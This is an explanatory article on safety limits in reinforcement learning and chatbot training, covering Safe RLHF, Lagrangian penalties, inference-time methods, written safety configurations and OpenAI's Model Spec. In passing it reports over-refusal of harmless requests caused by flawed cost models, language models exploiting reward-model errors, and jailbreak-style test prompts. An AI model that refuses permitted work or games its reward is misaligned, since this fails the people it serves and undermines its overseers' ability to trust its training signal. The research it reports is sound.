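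The algorithm starts with a fallback policy known to be safe. Before each episode, it calculates the highest cost that a new policy could plausibly have, given the data so far, and uses the fallback often enough to keep the average cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, the fallback has 5, and the new policy might have as many as 45. The robot chooses between the two policies at random, using the fallback half the time. Once further data lower the worst case to 30, it needs the fallback only a fifth of the time.

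With high probability, every policy the robot uses has zero violation by this measure. But the measure averages over the coin toss, so the robot may still average 45 unsafe steps in the episodes where it uses the new policy. If the robot doesn't know a safe policy in advance, it has to find one first, and the algorithm guarantees only that the total violation stops growing after that search.

When the company states its priorities, the algorithm compares each objective with the best total that any safe policy could achieve for it. It picks the policy with the lowest value of

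μ log Σ exp(wᵢgᵢ/μ)

Here gᵢ is the shortfall on objective i plus a small constant, wᵢ is the weight of that objective, and μ is a smoothing constant. When μ is small, the formula approximates the largest weighted shortfall, so the algorithm concentrates on the worst-performing objective. As long as every objective has some weight, policies with different outcomes can't tie for the best score, as they can with a weighted sum. A company can also reach every point on the Pareto front of safe policies by varying the weights.

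Training without a limit and then discarding the unsafe policies can lose the best safe policy. Suppose an unsafe policy delivers 90 parcels and 50 meals, and the best safe one delivers 80 and 45. A set that keeps only undominated policies would include the first and drop the second, so the best safe policy would already be missing when the operator discarded the unsafe one.

The guarantees cover problems with finitely many states and may need enormous amounts of data. The part of the bound that depends on exploration is proportional to

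(H/m)² H⁴ |S|² √(|A|/T)

for limits on total cost, where H is the number of steps per episode, m is the fallback's margin below the limit, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 5, this expression falls to 1 only after 64 trillion episodes. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the bound is no help in planning a trial.

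The theorems cover changes to the priorities after exploration, but not changes to the limits. If the city tightened its limit, the recorded data would probably still be enough, because every policy that meets the new limit also meets the old one. The robot would also need a fallback that meets the new limit. Loosening the limit would be harder, because the data come only from policies that met the old one.

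## Safety limits in language models

Companies that train chatbots also have to choose between a penalty and a limit. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the average score of its responses. But the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful.

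### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In the simplest design, people judge which response is better overall, and the model is trained on that single score. A slightly more flexible design scores helpfulness and harm separately, then combines the scores with a fixed weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm. Labellers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost within a threshold, using a Lagrange multiplier.

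Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent on the researchers' test prompts. The safety limit doesn't explain the whole drop, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. For a more direct comparison with fixed penalties, they trained models with seven penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 100. Training sacrificed harmlessness at coefficients of 0.5 or less and helpfulness at 5 or more. Coefficients of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, which judged the responses, still preferred those produced after Safe RLHF.

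The team tested only one model, in 2023, and tried no fixed coefficients between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. There is also a theoretical reason to think the right fixed coefficient could have matched the limit.

### The best policy under a drift penalty

RLHF usually includes a second penalty, for drifting away from the original model. Without it, the language model may lose fluency or learn to exploit errors in the reward model. The constrained problem is then to maximise

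E[r] − β × D(π, π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ d

where π_ref is the original model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. For any given λ, the best policy has a simple form, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) derive in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)

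A response's probability rises from its original value if the response is helpful and falls if it is harmful. The helpfulness and harm scores change the probability more when β is small.

Suppose a chatbot is originally equally likely to give a careful answer, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or a reckless one, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The expected cost is then the chance of a reckless answer. Under the formula, the odds of a reckless answer are exp((1 − λ)/β), so the coefficient that gives a chance of exactly d is

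λ = 1 + β ln((1 − d)/d)

| Limit on reckless answers | λ when β = 1 | λ when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 2.39 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 3.20 | 1.22 |
| 1% | 5.60 | 1.46 |

Each limit needs its own λ, so a chatbot trained for a limit of 20 per cent won't meet a limit of 10 per cent. The right λ also depends on β. With λ = 2.39, the chatbot gives reckless answers 20 per cent of the time at β = 1, but only about once in a million answers at β = 0.1. An engineer who weakened the drift penalty without changing λ would get a far more cautious chatbot than intended.

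The drift penalty also removes the ties that caused trouble in Szepesvári's two-state example. Each λ then has exactly one best policy, so a fixed penalty with the right coefficient has the constrained solution as its only optimum, provided some policy stays strictly within the limit. As β shrinks, the coefficients in the table all approach 1, and the tie returns when β reaches zero. Safe RLHF also used a drift penalty, so its advantage over fixed weights probably came from finding a better coefficient or from differences in training, rather than from reaching a policy that no fixed penalty could make optimal.

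### Calculating the coefficient before training

The formula also gives engineers a cheaper way to find λ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. For a limit on cost, the function to minimise is

D(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_y exp((r − λc)/β) ] + λd

where the responses y all come from the original model. Engineers can therefore estimate D(λ) without training anything. They collect responses, score them once for reward and cost, and reweight those scores for each candidate λ. The slope of D is d minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ, so the lowest point is where the cost equals the limit. Raising λ never raises the expected cost of that policy, which makes the search easy: if the predicted cost is too high, λ has to go up.

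The engineers then train the language model once with the coefficient they found. This method needs no full training runs to tune the coefficient, whereas Ramirez and colleagues needed seven. A new limit still requires one new training run, because the finished model doesn't take λ as an input.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. They reused the scores for eight safety requirements, each stated as an improvement over the original model. The predicted improvements were close to those of the trained models, which nearly met their requirements. But the predictions and measurements both relied on the same safety model, so the test provides little evidence about whether people would have found the responses safer. Under the paper's theorem, the guarantee weakens as the safety model's errors grow.

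Estimating λ also requires a large enough sample. The estimate stabilized at about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict requirements. This is probably because very safe responses are rare in small samples, and the calculation can only shift probability towards responses in the sample.

The requirements ranged from −1.4 to 5.4 units of the safety model's score. People outside the project can't interpret these units, so this threshold is no easier to debate than a coefficient. A company could instead measure and publish the share of harmful responses at each setting.

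### Changing the limit while the model answers

Engineers can avoid even the single training run by leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its responses. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N complete responses and the user sees only the one with the highest r − λc. Chittepu and colleagues calculate λ from a small set of scored responses, as in the one-shot method. To change the limit, the operator recalculates λ, and the new limit applies from the next answer.

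The tests used two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. With best-of-N, any penalty weight λ below the calculated value broke the safety limit, and any λ above it gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. On Llama, where the calculated λ was 0.6, the responses were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, which builds the safety requirement into supervised training, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. The operator therefore gives up some quality to be able to adjust the limit, and must also generate N responses for each one the user sees.

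These rankings come from learned scorers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, best-of-N scored about the same with no penalty, the calculated penalty or an excessive one. Chittepu and colleagues think the judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness both reflected general quality, because they had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. That is plausible, but having people compare the responses would settle the question better.

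The theory also has a gap, because the calculated λ is right for a policy with a particular β, whereas best-of-N diverges from the original model by an amount that depends on N. This divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for 10 responses and 3.6 for 100. An operator who changes N should therefore measure the cost again.

Another approach steers the model as it writes. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a scorer to predict, from an unfinished response, how good the finished one will be. Before each word or word piece, the program multiplies the original model's probabilities by exp(strength × predicted score). Operators can combine several scorers and change their weights without further training. In a variant, the program repeatedly writes K short continuations and keeps the best. This variant matched the reward of best-of-N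 with up to ten times fewer samples, and users don't have to wait for complete responses.

Mudgal and colleagues used a single scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so their experiments don't show how well an operator could adjust harmlessness alone. Chittepu and colleagues separated the two and found that the scorer method's responses became steadily more harmless as λ rose, but were less helpful than the untreated model's when rated by learned scorers. The calculated λ is only a rule of thumb here, because choosing each word by its predicted score doesn't reproduce the policy in the formula.

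### When the cost model reacts to words

All these methods depend on the cost model. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to alarming words more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that this takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model rates this answer unsafe.

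A separate objection is that training the cost model on rankings can lead it to score safe responses as unsafe. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push the least safe one towards a higher cost, and this pressure can outweigh its "safe" label. A limit on such a cost would make the chatbot refuse harmless requests.

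An alternative to Safe RLHF's cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 examples labeled only as safe or unsafe. Both were tested on responses from two chatbots to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96, close to human reviewers at 0.89 and 0.92, while the cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

Dai and colleagues had also tried a classifier and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two results are compatible if labels and rankings provide different information. A label shows where the boundary lies, while a ranking also shows which of two harmful answers is less bad, and training needs that information when most answers are still harmful. The two teams also used different data.

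Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ, for each unit of average cost above the threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a policy can gain at most R by breaking the limit, so the best policy exceeds it by no more than R/λ. Human reviewers compared the resulting chatbot with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, it won 59 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness. Since the cost model and the penalty both changed, these results don't show that a fixed penalty works better than a multiplier.

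The team also tested 120 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. It counted 106 safe responses from its own chatbot and 22 from Safe RLHF, but it used its own cost model to judge which responses were safe. Despite the word "certifiable", the guarantee covers only the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

Other recent work changes the form of the limit or extends it to other kinds of models. Chittepu and colleagues describe two of their earlier methods. HC-RLHF replaces the plain limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the multiplier method to models that handle images as well as text. It divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too big.

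### Limits written in words

A game studio may want a chatbot that describes blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs, a rule that no single number can express. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) propose letting an authorised person, such as the studio's safety expert, write a *safety configuration* in ordinary language. The model's provider reviews the text, changes it if necessary and puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. End users can't edit the configuration.

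A language model can act as a threshold-conditioned policy that receives its safety limits as text instead of a number, but it has to learn to respond to that text. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful content into eight categories, each of which could be allowed or forbidden, giving 256 combinations. They used ten templates to turn these into 2,560 written configurations. They then paired about 39,700 prompts with four configurations each, so the same request was sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, and the model had to read the configuration to determine which applied.

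GPT-4o and a version of it with the safety training removed wrote responses, and a language model judged what each one contained. A response got a small error for each allowed risk, a medium one for not addressing the request and a large one for each forbidden risk. The preferred response in each pair contained no forbidden risk, and the rejected one had a larger error. This produced 122,000 pairs for fine-tuning. The researchers left out weapons, drugs and sexual content to test the model on configurations it hadn't seen.

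The main test had 3,200 prompts and eight configurations, three of them unseen. GPT-4o rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 1. The rating counted as positive if the response obeyed the configuration and negative if it didn't, so a refusal with no helpful content scored 0. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Seen: score | Seen: helpful and safe | Seen: helpful but unsafe | Unseen: score | Unseen: helpful and safe | Unseen: helpful but unsafe |
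|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned, filtering its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score on seen configurations but also nearly tripled the share of unsafe answers. The score could rise despite this because it uses a fixed penalty, in which one helpful safe answer offsets one equally helpful unsafe answer. If the studio had set a limit of 2 per cent on unsafe answers, only the first method would have met it, and only on seen configurations.

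In a smaller test that was closer to real use, red-teaming specialists, who look for harmful behaviour, wrote five detailed configurations with 40 prompts each, and people judged the responses. The fine-tuned model gave helpful, safe answers to 77 per cent of the prompts and helpful but unsafe ones to 8 per cent. One configuration was for a book publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that forbids alcohol. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the model wrote about one that serves juice, coffee and tea. It had particular difficulty with requests it was allowed to fulfil only in part.

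The fine-tuning reduced general ability only slightly, as the average score on four standard tests fell from 75.2 to 74.3. These models are from 2024, and today's much stronger models may follow a long configuration without special training.

### Checking a written limit

A written configuration is easier to state than a numerical threshold, since the person writing it doesn't need to know anything about cost models. But compliance is harder to verify, because somebody has to decide whether each answer obeys the text, and phrases such as "certain levels" of violence leave room for disagreement. A limit on collisions is easier to check because an auditor only has to count them.

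Most written rules also don't say how often the chatbot may break them. Read literally, the ban on severed limbs allows no exceptions, yet the best model in the human test gave unsafe answers to 8 per cent of prompts. A studio could combine the two kinds of limit by defining a breach in writing and setting a maximum breach rate on an agreed set of prompts.

It can also be unclear whether a new configuration is stricter than the old one. A limit of 10 is always stricter than a limit of 25, but a configuration text revised to allow insults and forbid blood is neither stricter nor looser overall. The provider can't assume a chatbot that passed under the old text will pass under the new one.

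A filter uses a separate classifier to score each answer and blocks any that score above a cut-off, which the operator can adjust without retraining the model. The limit applies to every answer, not just to the average, but the filter is only as accurate as the classifier. When a user asked how to get sensitive information from government databases, one chatbot refused and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues' classifier gave this refusal a score of 0.35, so a cut-off of 0.3 would have blocked it. In the table above, filtering reduced unsafe answers from 5.2 to 3.0 per cent on seen configurations, but it also reduced the share of answers that were both helpful and safe by 6.5 percentage points.

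### Rules that customers can and can't change

OpenAI combines fixed and adjustable rules in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one if two conflict. Users and developers (the businesses that build products on the models) cannot override the hard rules, which are relatively few and mostly prohibitions. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard rule takes priority over the request.

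Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, the model has a default policy against abuse, but a user who asks for a humorous roasting should generally get one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains why the company uses both defaults and rules. OpenAI wants to give users as much freedom to customise the tool as is safe and feasible, while rules reduce the risks of a system that interacts with hundreds of millions of people. The document adds that a model's behaviour alone can't prevent every harm.

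Only the Model Spec's hard rules set a minimum standard of safety, as a city does when it sets a maximum number of unsafe steps and lets the delivery company choose any stricter limit. The defaults can be loosened as well as tightened, as in the roasting example.

Levels of authority determine which instruction should take priority, but the model must still be able to follow it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which they believed OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by authority. It scored 0.281 without a safety configuration, 0.251 with one, and 0.222 with a configuration and five examples. A business that changes a default should therefore test the result, even if the rules permit the change.

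The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on 29 October that revised the guidance on human oversight and side effects and adjusted some defaults. A customer can change a default from the next answer onward by writing an instruction, but a rule that OpenAI rewrites doesn't affect a deployed model until the company changes the model's training or standing instructions.
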